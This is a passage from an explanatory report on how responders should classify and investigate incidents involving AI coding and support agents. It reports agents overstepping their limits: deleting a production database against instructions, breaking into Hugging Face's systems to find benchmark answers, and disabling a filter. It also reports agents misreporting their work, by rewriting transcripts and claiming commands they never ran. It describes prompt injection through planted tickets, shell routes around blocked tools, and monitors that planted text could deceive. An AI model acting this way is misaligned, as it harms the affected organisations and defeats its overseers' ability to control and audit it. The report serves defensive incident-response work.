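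This result is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. In the two stricter modes, Codex CLI runs inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces, and Claude Code asks for approval. Both protections held, so a responder needs to know which mode the agent was running in. The product's name alone isn't enough to determine what the agent could write.

In the other boundary experiment, the agents were asked to fetch a page from an internal host, a machine that outsiders should not be able to reach. Claude Code and Gemini CLI each have a built-in web fetch tool that checks the address, while Codex CLI has no built-in fetch tool. A shell command reached the internal host under all three agents.

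| Product | Built-in fetch tool | Shell command in scripted runs | Real-model runs that reached the internal host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Checks the address | Reached the host | 0 of 5 (never tried) |
| Codex CLI | None | Reached the host | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini CLI | Checks the address | Reached the host | 1 of 5 |

All three products used the same model, so the differences in the last column probably come from each product's instructions and tools. The scripted run got through on Claude Code, so its zero is not evidence of a barrier. If its agent had followed a planted instruction to use the shell, the harness would not have stopped the request.

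The two experiments suggest that responders should investigate further when they find a refusal in the agent's log. If the file tool blocked a write, a responder may conclude that the attempt failed, but the agent may have made the same write through the shell a moment later.

Of the 25 mechanisms, 16 behaved as Li and colleagues expected from the documents, and seven needed a more precise description. The other two had seemed to be missing but were actually degraded. Other experiments revealed weaknesses in how the products resume sessions, stop tasks, keep notes and use a second model to approve actions.

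### Other studies with the same comparison

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) independently made a similar comparison in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They compare the model to an untrusted user, the software around it to the kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls access to everything else), and tools to the requests that a user's programs make to the kernel. Li and colleagues instead compare the model to the processor.

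Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user. Operating systems expect some users to be careless or malicious and should survive them, so on this view a hijacked model is a routine event, and investigators need to ask whether the model got past the kernel. If the model is instead compared to a processor, a hijack would leave nothing on the machine to trust. The untrusted-user comparison seems the better guide for responders, since it gives them something definite to check.

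Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four general-purpose agents, mostly with the recommended default settings. They left out coding agents because they considered those agents' environment more tightly controlled. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, and 11 worked on NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper. Seven worked on IronClaw, which was built with security as its main aim, and seven worked on Nanobot, which is deliberately small.

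Five of the attacks tested sandboxing, for example by trying to overwrite the agent's program or steal credentials from the host. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, fell to all five, while the other three agents together fell to only two. But two attacks worked on all four agents. One let a user extract another user's conversations, and the other made the agent send messages to people it should not have contacted. Neither requires a break-in to the host, so a team that checked only for a break-in could declare the machine clean while the agent was still leaking conversations.

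Niu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They ran 406 attack tasks on working copies of the platforms, planted fake credentials and checked whether any leaked. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 51.7% on NemoClaw. They say NemoClaw separates the agent's main process from the one that runs its tools. This protection did well against attacks on the host but made almost no difference against this wider range of attacks.

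In their results, the success rate of attacks on OpenClaw ranged from 21.9% with one model to 69.7% with another. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the exact rates will have dated, but a threefold spread on identical software means that the model matters a great deal to whether an attack works. Li and colleagues' map cannot account for this spread because it sets the model aside as the processor. Niu and colleagues themselves offer the computer-system view only as a "motivating analogy".

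*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the strictest position, always treating the model as untrusted, whether a harmful action comes from an outside attacker, an error or an objective that has drifted from what its developers intended. Security should instead depend on the components that enforce the rules, which security engineers call the trusted computing base.

The paper is about design, but the principle is useful in incident response because it lets the team start before anyone knows the cause. Responders can first ask what the agent could reach and whether anything reliable limited it, then determine later who directed it. The application label makes this harder because it fits well only after someone has found an ordinary fault.

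### Where the comparison is weak

The phrase "ring 0" overstates what Li and colleagues' evidence shows. Ring 0 is the processor privilege level reserved for the kernel, and code running there can alter any file, load drivers and hide from security software. They use the phrase only for the agent's default of acting with its user's full authority. If that user has an ordinary account, a hijacked agent cannot change the kernel without exploiting a further flaw, so responders don't have to assume that the whole operating system is untrustworthy. They have much less reason to trust it if the agent ran under an administrator's account.

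An ordinary user's authority is often all an attacker needs. Li and colleagues found that in Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, one process could read another's environment variables, where programs often keep secret keys, if both processes belonged to the same user. When they asked the agents to read such a secret, Codex CLI printed it in all five runs and Claude Code in four, while Gemini CLI masked it every time. The masking came from the model, since the harness did nothing to prevent the read.

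Li and colleagues based 84 of the map's 116 verdicts solely on their own reading of documentation and design, without an experiment or outside study. They estimate that if those verdicts changed as often as the tested ones did, at least half of the mechanisms would still be missing. That estimate barely holds, since seven changes would leave 58 of the 116 missing, which is exactly half. But they favoured testing mechanisms that documentation could not settle, so the untested verdicts may be less likely to change than the estimate assumes.

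The experiments covered one model and particular product versions, and the agents ran unattended. The lack of a user matters most for approval prompts, because an action that needs approval doesn't happen if nobody is there to approve it. A developer who is present may well approve it, especially after many earlier requests. The experiments also measured whether a boundary held, not how often an attacker would get past it. Niu and colleagues report attack rates, but for different products.

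The three criteria show that operating-system protections are relevant to agents, but they don't prove that an incident needs an operating-system response. A web browser arguably meets them too: it divides memory and network connections among many pages, controls what each page can reach, and keeps settings and extensions from one day to the next. Yet responders who find a malicious extension usually start by removing it and checking which accounts it could see, and they don't treat the browser as a second computer.

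Li and colleagues identify five problems for which operating systems offer no ready defence. An agent writes its own audit log. It trusts whatever it loads when it resumes a session. It has no reliable clock of its own. It receives errors as text, which an attacker may have written. It also consumes tokens, so exhausting them costs money directly, as the accounting agent's owners found.

Whether a false date misleads an agent can depend on where it comes from. A false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs because the agents checked the real date themselves, but when a tool returned a false time, they accepted it in all 15 runs. An agent might therefore deploy software during a freeze because a tool gave it the wrong date, and a conventional intrusion playbook has no step to check for this.

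### What each investigation would cover

The table below combines ordinary intrusion practice with what one can infer from Li and colleagues' map.

| | Host intrusion | Agent intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Processes running under a user's account | The agent's choice of next step and the files that shape it |
| Where responders look | Running programs, changed files, scheduled jobs and network connections | Everything the agent read, plus its settings, memory files, skills, tool servers and saved sessions |
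| What they compare it with | A clean copy of the operating system | A reviewed copy of the agent's settings, skills and notes |
| What they can easily miss | A planted line in a text file, which a backup may restore | A program that the agent started and that keeps running after the session ends |

An open-ended agent with a command line and a lasting memory needs both a host investigation and an agent investigation. The host team can use the tools it already has. The agent investigation is harder to staff because it needs someone who knows which files the product loads at start-up and what they should contain. That person is probably on the product team, so responders still need developers when they classify the incident as an intrusion. The classification changes who leads the response and what everyone assumes until there is better evidence.

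For other agents, one investigation may be enough. AutoGPT, one of the five systems in Li and colleagues' survey, runs its file and shell operations in a remote sandbox and has no tool for the user's own machine. If someone hijacks it, taking the user's laptop for examination achieves very little unless there are signs the attack began there. A host team has even less to look for when the agent sorts invoices into spending categories and has no command line or memory.

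The intrusion label also causes more disruption when it is wrong. Accidents are common, as Halamish and Tokarev's 188 cases showed, and a full investigation can take a developer's machine out of use for days. Responders can limit the disruption by saving the evidence immediately and waiting to decide whether to rebuild until they have seen what the agent was able to run.

Both investigations also focus on the machine. If a hijacked agent used a developer's token to copy a code repository from a cloud service, the copying happened off that machine and under a valid account. Cleaning the laptop and restoring the agent's files would leave that token working.

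## Two further classifications: a compromised identity and a control incident

When a hijacked agent copies a code repository from a cloud service, it presents a valid token and makes requests that its account permits. Security teams already have a playbook for harm done through a valid account, because people often steal passwords and keys. Some security companies and government agencies want organisations to manage agents as accounts. US agencies have also defined a separate kind of incident for agents that break their operator's rules when nobody told them to.

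### The agent as a service account

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. A nightly backup job, for example, uses one to read the files it copies. An agent also needs a way to access other systems. It may hold a token, which a system accepts in place of a login, or use a grant, which is a person's permission for one application to act for them in another.

On this view, responders should start with the account and find out which systems accept it, what it is allowed to do in each, and what it did during the incident. Whoever steers the agent can do only what its account allows in the payroll system, but a thief who copies the credentials may be able to do the same from any machine. The investigation therefore needs the people who run the company's login systems and the owners of each affected service, who would have little part in examining a laptop.

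An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity-security products, made this case in an article the company sponsored on the news site BleepingComputer. According to a summary in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, the expert argues that the first question in any incident is whose credentials were involved, not why it happened. In an identity log, a hijacked or misled agent looks like a compromised service account that works faster.

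In one of the article's examples, OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had leaked. The leak affected 1.4% of users, and some reported unauthorised charges of between a few hundred dollars and $1,700 in a single night. Only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, and only the account holder, who may not know about the leak, can ask the provider to do so. Even if OpenCode had fixed its software and rebuilt its servers, the charges could have continued.

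Stolen credentials can also quickly turn a host intrusion into an identity incident, because an attacker who has them may no longer need the agent or the host. The security company Elastic studied intrusions between April and September 2026 and found attackers running commands through Claude Code on Windows and the ChatGPT desktop application on macOS. According to DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software*, one command read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then extracted the user's saved passwords.

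In 27 other cases, which involved password-stealing malware, the attackers logged in an average of eight minutes after infection. Few companies can respond at that speed. In a Keeper Security survey cited in a vendor's comment in Global Security Mag, only 24% of German companies said they could detect misused credentials within minutes.

The comparison with service accounts has limits. A backup job makes much the same requests every night, so an unusual one stands out, while an agent's requests change with each task. According to Lebanon24, BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands requested by coding agents over four weeks in response to roughly 132,000 prompts, an average of nearly ten per prompt. The user may not have anticipated any of them. An agent's account opening an unfamiliar database is therefore much weaker evidence of compromise than a backup account doing the same.

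### Confused deputies and separate identities

Government agencies have endorsed part of the identity view. NSA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on April 30, jointly with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies. The guidance includes the confused-deputy scenario, in which someone with few privileges acts through a trusted agent.

Suppose a contractor can't open the salary file but can comment on a shared project plan. The human resources agent reads the plan and can open the salary file, so the contractor leaves a comment that gets the agent to copy the file into the plan. The file server records the agent opening a file it opens every week. TechInformed notes that such logs can look legitimate and delay detection because the action runs under the agent's trusted identity.

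The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. Operators should keep a registry of trusted agents, tie each identity to an authorised role and refuse any agent or key not in the registry. Agents and services should also authenticate each other whenever they connect.

Separate identities help responders trace an agent's actions and stop that agent without stopping others. If an agent borrows a developer's login, the receiving system attributes the agent's actions to the developer, and an investigator can't easily tell which of the two acted. If three agents share one key, an investigator may not know which of them acted, and disabling the key stops all three. BeyondTrust's expert suggests that organisations measure their readiness by how quickly they can list every credential an agent can use and distinguish a user's actions from those the agent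 took in that user's name.

Many organisations would probably do badly on that measure. BeyondTrust (2026) reports that some organisations it studied had well over 1,000 agents, many of which their security teams did not fully know about. It found some agents with privileges comparable to a human administrator's, and others using keys that nobody ever replaced. It also reports that the number of agents grew by 466.7% in a year. The company drew these figures from its own product and published them to promote it, and none of them measures how often agents are hijacked.

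Official help with agent identities is at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence released a concept paper in February 2026 that covers identity and authorisation for agents. David Soto, head of security at the security company Trellix, described the government's efforts as "barely starting" in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

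### Where the identity is sound and the instructions are not

The word "compromised" covers two different things. If a thief copies an agent's key, the agent's identity is compromised, because someone else can now use it. In a prompt injection, the key may never leave the agent. The right program is still using the right credential on the right machine, but an outsider has chosen what the program does.

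Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a fictional exercise for response teams, shows why this matters. In it, a 35-person company that sells reservation software to hotels has built an agent, Harbor, to answer support tickets. Harbor's credential can read and change any customer's records. Company policy is to replace such credentials every 90 days, but nobody added Harbor's to the list. One morning, the credential is used to change records unrelated to the ticket Harbor is answering, and the changes eventually affect 19 customers.

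The team doesn't know whether Harbor has malfunctioned, an outsider has its key, or a customer has put an instruction in a ticket. If the team classified the incident as a compromised identity, it would replace Harbor's credential. That is a sensible early step in all three cases, but it removes the cause only if an outsider has the key.

| Cause | Who is using the credential | What remains after the team replaces it |
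|---|---|---|
| An outsider copied the key | The outsider | Whatever the outsider changed, and the weakness that exposed the key |
| A customer planted an instruction | Harbor, steered by the customer | The ticket, which Harbor may read again with its new key |
| Harbor malfunctioned | Harbor | The fault |

If a customer planted the instruction, the new credential is as exposed to misuse as the old one. The team also needs to find the ticket, using the agent investigation described in the previous section. An identity specialist who sees no login from an unfamiliar address might wrongly conclude that nobody outside the company was involved.

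Stronger proof of identity doesn't solve this. The joint guidance, as jcmunera.pages.dev summarises it, recommends that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code before they make a privileged call. This would catch an attacker who had replaced the agent's program, but not a planted ticket, which changes what the model reads, not the code. The same summary also recommends short-lived credentials and privileges that end with each sub-task. These are more useful against prompt injection because they reduce what an outsider can do through the agent, whatever it reads.

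ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop identified the same gap, finding that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. They still wanted stronger management of the accounts and permissions that agents use. These positions are compatible because a hijacked agent's identity is a good guide to what it could have touched outside its own host, even though it explains little about why the agent acted as it did.

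### What the agencies mean by a control incident

The last of the four labels, "SI control incident", comes from the key practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on October 16, 2026. "SI" is the US government's term for AI. According to National Law Review, the label covers occurrences in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight.

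An action therefore has to meet three conditions. It must be significant, so saving a harmless file in the wrong folder doesn't qualify. It must breach a limit that the operator set, even if the operator never wrote it down. And it must be uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

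A control incident need not involve computer security. The agencies' examples include an agent that operates physical equipment in an unauthorised way, contacts outsiders without permission or makes unauthorised financial transactions. They distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from incidents as defined in statute, in which an information system is the target. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another organisation's systems without anyone directing it.

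Under the third condition, actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, and so do those of a model with an intentional backdoor, which someone has built to misbehave in certain circumstances. A compromised agent's actions are therefore not a control incident. The label applies when investigators have looked for an outsider and concluded that there wasn't one.

The definition gives mostly clear results for the earlier examples. The PocketOS agent that deleted a production database against explicit safety instructions seems to meet all three conditions. The support agent that sent order histories to an outsider does not, because it was following instructions in a planted ticket. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill is harder to classify. It had permission to use the databases and tools, but its operator presumably had an implicit policy against spending that much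 on one corrupted record. If implicit policies like this one count, almost any expensive malfunction could qualify.

Mixed cases are also difficult to classify. Suppose a planted instruction tells an agent to send a file to an outside address, and a filter blocks the message. The agent then switches off the filter, which the attacker never mentioned. One reading is that the attacker instructed the whole episode, because the agent was still pursuing the attacker's goal. Another is that the agent chose to disable a security control, which its developers would want to know. National Law Review writes that the agencies do not treat injected instructions as the "primary cause" of a control incident, which may allow the second reading.

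The label is useful because it directs responders to a different kind of cause. They can find and remove a ticket that an attacker planted, but when nobody instructed the action, the cause may be in the model, its training or the way the operator set up the task. Other agents with the same model and set-up may then do the same thing. Under the key practices, operators should therefore investigate similar agents as well as the one that misbehaved. A team following an ordinary intrusion playbook would do this only if it suspected that the attacker had reached the other agents.

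The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA describing the main concern as unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards or other high-risk, non-public systems". The practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. A company whose purchased support agent misbehaves can use the definition, but much of the accompanying advice is written for operators who have the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does.

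### Objections from two vendors

BeyondTrust's expert objects that the distinction between instructed and uninstructed actions is hard to apply. When an incident starts, usually nobody knows what led the agent to act. An investigator has an identity, its permissions and a record of actions, according to Lebanon24. The expert's company sells products for those three things, but the point is sound, as the earlier example of the deleted customer folder showed.

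This objection is weaker against the definition itself. Doctors can't always name a disease at first, but the name is still useful later for choosing a treatment and counting cases. Similarly, responders can classify an event as a "control incident" after they have looked for an outside instruction. The label is a poor choice for the first hour because a team that adopts it too early may stop looking for an attacker.

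Even a full investigation may not settle whether an action was instructed. Investigators can show that it was by finding the instruction, but to show that it wasn't, they have to rule out everything the agent read and any backdoor in the model. Most customers of a model provider have no means of checking for a backdoor. In practice, "uninstructed" will often mean that investigators found no instruction in the records they had.

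The second vendor is Mitiga, a security company whose co-founder and chief operating officer wrote TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The article points out that the key practices name four layers to monitor (the model, the harness, the host and the network) but leave out identity. Much of the harm happens in the identity layer, because a deployed agent acts on other systems through tokens and grants. Identity logs are also independent evidence, because the agent doesn't write them.

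The omission is real but fairly narrow. The practices call for limiting each agent's access to what its task requires and for revoking credentials after an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that the practices refer readers to a separate NIST report on protecting identity tokens. BeyondTrust's expert considers identity the strongest part of the document, although the document seldom uses the word. Two security vendors thus hold nearly opposite views of how well the 14-page document covers identity. They agree that a company deploying agents should look at identity first, although both would be expected to recommend that.

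Mitiga also objects that the document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, rather than the people agents harm. Four AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and the executive counts more than 80. About half reached an outside party, including Australia's Medicare portal and forms run by the US State Department. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

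These numbers don't measure how often agents behave this way. Lebanon24 cites one laboratory's disclosure of six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The rate in the UK AI Security Institute's tests was far higher, but the institute had loosened the safeguards. The rate evidently depends on the task and the controls, and an ordinary company has no good estimate of its own rate.

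In some of Anthropic's cases, it is also unclear whether the agent's actions count as "uninstructed". According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. An agent in that position might do exactly what its operator asked and break into a real organisation's systems. That organisation would have suffered an intrusion, but it would be odd to say that the agent had departed from its mandate. Anthropic mainly blamed failures in the harness and its operations.

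### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its production systems by the OpenAI agents mentioned in the previous section. OpenAI had been testing the agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. KESQ's *The AI agents never broke in. They logged in* (2026) reports that the agents spent days working through Hugging Face's systems and that no person chose the targets or the next step. The agents were looking for solutions to benchmark problems they had failed to solve, according to an MIT Technology Review article that Lebanon24 describes. OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it.

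For OpenAI, this fits the definition of a control incident, though the agencies published that definition three months later. The agents' actions were significant and defeated controls that OpenAI had imposed to confine the test. Neither OpenAI nor an attacker had told the agents to enter another company's systems. Training that rewards a kind of behaviour makes it more likely but isn't an instruction to take a particular action, so on the most natural reading the actions were still uninstructed.

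For Hugging Face, the event was an intrusion. An outsider had entered its systems without authority, which meets the first condition of the federal definition of an incident whether the outsider was a criminal or another company's test.

| | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Ran the agents | Owned systems that the agents entered |
| Classification | Control incident | Intrusion |
| What it most needed to find out | Why the agents left their task, and whether others would | What the intruder had reached, changed and left behind |
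| Evidence closest to hand | The agents' instructions, training and recorded steps | Logs from its own machines and accounts |

Hugging Face's responders could not have determined from their own logs whether anyone had directed the agents. Elastic's later analysis, which DQ Channels summarises, found signs of automation, including repeated commands seconds apart and an exploit followed by a basic coding error. These signs suggest that software was carrying out the attack, but they don't show who, if anyone, had directed it, since criminals also automate their attacks.

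Elastic found an exploit, which suggests that identity was only part of the case. KESQ's headline presents the case as a matter of identity, in which the agents logged in and never broke in. A team that accepted the headline and looked only at accounts could have missed a software flaw that needed fixing.

The two classifications are compatible because they belong to different organisations. OpenAI could call the event a control incident without implying that Hugging Face's intrusion was any less serious. The problem comes when one party's label determines what the other learns. For example, the operator might regard the event as a research finding about a model's behaviour while the victim is still looking for an intruder and lacks the records that would explain what happened.

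A single company can be in both positions. If its coding agent finds a key in a configuration file and uses it to enter the payroll system without anyone directing it, the team that runs the agent has a control incident and the payroll team has an intrusion. Both teams need to investigate, and the payroll team can start before anyone has explained the agent's behaviour.

### NIST's plan for two kinds of guidance

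NIST uses the division between attacks and unintended actions in its plans for SP 800-61, its general incident response guide. At the May workshop, NIST described AI as the "object" of an attack in one category of incident and the "subject" that causes harm in the other. Internal Report 8621, NIST's November report on the workshop, keeps this division in the proposed Part A, on attacks, and the possible Part B, on misuse and malfunction.

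A hijacked agent would presumably belong in Part A because someone attacked it, as would an agent whose key a thief had copied. An agent that deleted a database by mistake would belong in Part B. According to MeriTalk, related guidance would cover incidents involving training data, models, autonomous agents, supporting infrastructure and suppliers.

Control incidents fit less well. The report also describes a separate document of voluntary principles for highly capable agents that exceed their task during training and evaluation. The October key practices match that description, but they are aimed mainly at laboratories. An ordinary business whose agent exceeds its task in everyday use, as PocketOS's did, would have to rely on Part B, which NIST has described only as possible.

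Dividing the guide this way would give organisations fuller instructions for each kind of incident, but responders would still have to choose between the parts before they knew the cause. When the first records changed, the team in the Harbor exercise could not tell which part applied. If the two parts shared their opening steps, that team could begin work and decide later. Otherwise, it would need another basis for choosing, such as which wrong choice would do more damage.

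## What to log, and which records can be trusted

A team should start saving records before it knows what kind of incident it has, because some records will not last. The kind of incident it suspects usually determines which records it saves. A product team opens the application's log, intrusion responders copy the disk and memory, and identity specialists pull the sign-in records. Each of these leaves out something that an agent investigation needs.

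### What each habit misses

An agent's application log is usually a trajectory log, which lists steps such as planning a search or opening a page. Cai and colleagues report that records of the individual function calls behind those steps are often sparse. Developers can't foresee which calls will matter in a new kind of attack, and some switch off detailed logging because it slows the program or captures private data.

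Logs can lack simpler details too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers ran existing agent logs through an automatic policy checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without that information, the checker couldn't enforce rules such as "no payment until a manager has approved it" and could only flag types of action that are risky in general.

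A disk image, a complete copy of a machine's storage, can hold a lot of information about an agent if the examiner knows where to look. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared the copies to see which files had changed. Nearly everything was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory, including current and earlier settings, credentials, memory files, skills, scheduled tasks and session transcripts. The transcripts were the richest source because they combined the conversation with the tool calls and any reasoning the model had written out.

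OpenClaw keeps its running log in a separate temporary folder, which many Linux systems empty when they restart. A responder who reboots the machine before copying that folder may lose the log. Disk and memory images also don't show what the agent's requests did on other systems, or the model's processing if a provider runs the model.

Sign-in records cover other systems and show which account acted, when and from where. But they look normal when an outsider steers the agent through content it reads.

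### Permitted activity by a legitimate user

The operating system's records can look just as normal. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Jie Li, 2026) describes the problem at supercomputing centres, where many researchers share a cluster of machines and submit their work as jobs to a scheduler.

In the paper's main example, a researcher belongs to two projects, A and B, and asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The agent has to read the job's log, where someone has planted an instruction. The agent then opens project B's files or submits an unrelated job. The researcher's account has permission to do both, so the operating system and the scheduler may record only permitted activity by a legitimate user. The agent has gone beyond its task, but neither system has a record of what that task was.

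Jie Li calls this a "hijacked authorized agent" and compares it with the controls such centres already have. Sign-in systems identify the user, file permissions determine what the account may open, and scheduler records show how much computing it used. None of them can distinguish the researcher's request from text in a poisoned log. Monitoring for data leaving the network may also miss a leak, because the agent routinely sends text to its model provider over an approved, encrypted connection. Investigators can't reconstruct the limits of the task from a log of the agent's actions alone. The agent or the software running it must also have recorded the task and linked it to those actions.

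This position paper presents a threat model in which the attacker has no stolen password or administrator access and can only influence what the agent reads. It reports no experiments or attack rates, so it leaves open how often such hijackings would succeed. The point about logs doesn't depend on those measurements, because it follows from what an access check tests. Jie Li is developing a benchmark, TaskBound, that will pair each task with an explicit policy and automatically check whether the agent stayed within it.

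Companies have made the same mistake with commercial products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests IBM researchers carried out in 2025. One development team had relied on cloud logging and monitoring that previously served ordinary applications. The monitoring looked for unusual behaviour, which is much harder to define for an agent that writes and runs new code in response to outside text.

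### Six kinds of evidence

SC Media lists six objects that responders need after an agent incident. The right-hand column applies them to the earlier example of a support agent that emailed order histories to an outsider.

| Object | What it contains | What it could show about the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | The operator's instructions, the request and everything the agent retrieved | The ticket with the planted instruction |
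| Tool and capability inventory | The tools the agent could call at the time | Whether it could also have issued refunds |
| Action log with decision trace | Each tool call, its parameters and its result | The email, and anything else the agent did after reading the ticket |
| Authority and delegation record | Who started the agent, and which permissions passed to it | The employee or program that assigned the work |
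| Output and downstream log | What other systems did with the agent's output | Any automated process that an altered order set off |
| Configuration snapshot | Versions of the model, instructions, settings and tools | Whether someone had changed the agent before the incident |

A decision trace records what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. SC Media distinguishes this from the model's internal reasoning, which most products do not expose. Some products show a summary of the reasoning, but nobody has verified that the summary matches the computation, so responders should treat it as a supplement. SC Media's article also recommends logging why the agent made each decision, but a decision trace doesn't record that directly, so an investigator has to infer it from the inputs and choices.

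The log should also include the calls that the harness refused. In their October key practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA tell operators to preserve rejected actions and tool calls, according to National Law Review. Investigators can use refusals to learn what an attacker was trying to reach and to look for a second attempt by another route, such as the shell writes that followed blocked file writes in the "Ring-0" experiments.

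Logs often have gaps where one agent delegates work to another. SC Media suggests testing whether the organisation can trace any agent credential in use back to the person who authorised the work within two minutes. A team that can't may disable the wrong account.

SC Media also recommends sending all of this to the tools that analysts already use, since a separate console for agents is likely to go unwatched. It says few organisations have a detailed register of what each agent should be doing. Until they have one, they can keep a manual list of the agents involved in their most consequential work, with each one's owner, identity and permitted tools.

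### Linking an action to its input

The six objects are much more useful if responders can connect them. In the earlier example, the support agent read a planted ticket at 10:02 and sent customer data outside the company at 10:40. The harness could have logged the email like this:

```
record:         rec-0042
time:           2026-12-01 10:40:07 UTC
agent:          support-agent-2, configuration 7f3a
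task:           answer open tickets (assigned by m.ortiz)
action:         send_email
recipient:      archive@outside.example
attachment:     order-history.csv
approval:       not required
result:         sent, message 88213
inputs so far:  in-1 = rec-0001  task from m.ortiz
                in-2 = rec-0007  ticket 4471, written by a customer
                in-3 = rec-0031  order database, 912 rows
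agent cited:    in-3
recipient first appeared in:  rec-0007
```

In the last few lines, the harness lists every input the model had received and ties each label to a stored record. It also searches those inputs for the recipient's address, which first appears in a customer's ticket and is not in the task. A responder can go straight to that ticket, even though the agent cited only the order database.

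The list tying labels to records is easy to leave out. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without it, using 64 cases from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. The agents had cited their inputs by labels such as "in-3", and two language models acted as investigators to identify the records behind the citations. Without the list, one of the models, Sonnet, named a source it had no evidence for in 26 of the 28 cases that required the list, when it should have answered that the evidence was insufficient.

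Sonnet guessed correctly in 22 of those 26 cases, so a reviewer who checked only whether the answers were right would have missed most of these guesses. When the researchers supplied the list, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported. A company that uses a model to read its logs should therefore require the model to cite a record for every finding. CISA's August logging guidance similarly treats AI outputs as derived data, not as authoritative records of events, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026).

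An agent's own citations don't reliably show what influenced it. While developing their attacks, Yun and colleagues recorded four incidents in 54 attacked runs. In all four, the agent's citation for its first unauthorised action left out the planted document. All four involved the same model and task, so they can't establish a general rate, but they are a good reason for the harness to list every input itself.

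Searching for a matching address finds only exact text, so an attacker could evade it by splitting the address between two documents. A match shows where the address appeared, but doesn't prove that the model followed an instruction there. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues for linking retrieved content to every later event, since a planted instruction may pass through several steps before the agent does anything harmful. Responders would then have a short list of suspect inputs even when no text matches.

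### Why the agent's own record is weak evidence

In a conventional operating system, the kernel writes the audit log, and monitored programs can't change it. A coding agent's transcript, however, is usually a file that the agent's own tools can reach. In Li and colleagues' container tests, Claude Code and Codex CLI rewrote their own transcripts in the permissive bypass mode. Gemini CLI had no specific protection for its transcript, but a filter happened to block the kind of shell command used to rewrite it.

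The experiment doesn't show that hijacked agents often rewrite their transcripts, but it does show that they can. An attacker steering one of these agents could have it remove the line that shows it reading the planted ticket. All three products also loaded forged transcript records when they resumed a session, so a false entry can affect the agent's later work as well as the investigation. The transcripts took their timestamps from the system clock, so investigators can rely on the order of events if they know that nobody altered the file.

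A transcript can be wrong even when no one has tampered with it. Li and colleagues point out that an agent may claim to have run a command it never ran. If an agent claims in a transcript that it deleted a leaked file, a responder should check the file server before closing that part of the case.

In some products, a second model reviews an agent's actions and decides whether to allow them. Its approvals look like independent evidence, so Li and colleagues tested two of these monitors, one in Claude Code and one in Codex CLI. They first simulated five kinds of failure, including an empty reply and a dropped connection. Both monitors blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's monitor approved 14 of 15. The exception involved a harmless test file, which the monitor classified as "irreversible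 local destruction". Its message then told the agent it could try another tool.

Both monitors are weak because they read the text of the proposed action, which the agent wrote. Codex CLI's reviewer also receives tool output and the agent's justification, so planted text could reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Codex CLI then stores the verdict in a file that the agent can edit. Li and colleagues did not try to trick a monitor into approving something harmful, so their results can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But an investigator should not treat an approval as proof that an action was legitimate, or trust the stored verdict more than the transcript.

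The agencies' key practices address both problems. Operators should prevent agents from interfering with monitoring or logs and assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor. After an incident, people should verify the key facts, and any model that cross-checks them should come from a different family than the agent's model.

A TechRadar contributor from Mitiga writes that an agent's account of its own actions is a claim to be checked against independent evidence, such as the log of the system that received its request. Together with Li and colleagues' results, this suggests who should write each of the main records.

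| Record | Who should write it | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, tool calls, refusals and results | A gateway or harness process that the agent's tools cannot alter | What the agent read and what it asked for |
| Approvals | The approval service, in its own storage | Whether anyone agreed to the action |
| Programs, files and network connections | The operating system or a security sensor, with copies sent off the host | What ran on the host, including anything a tool call started |
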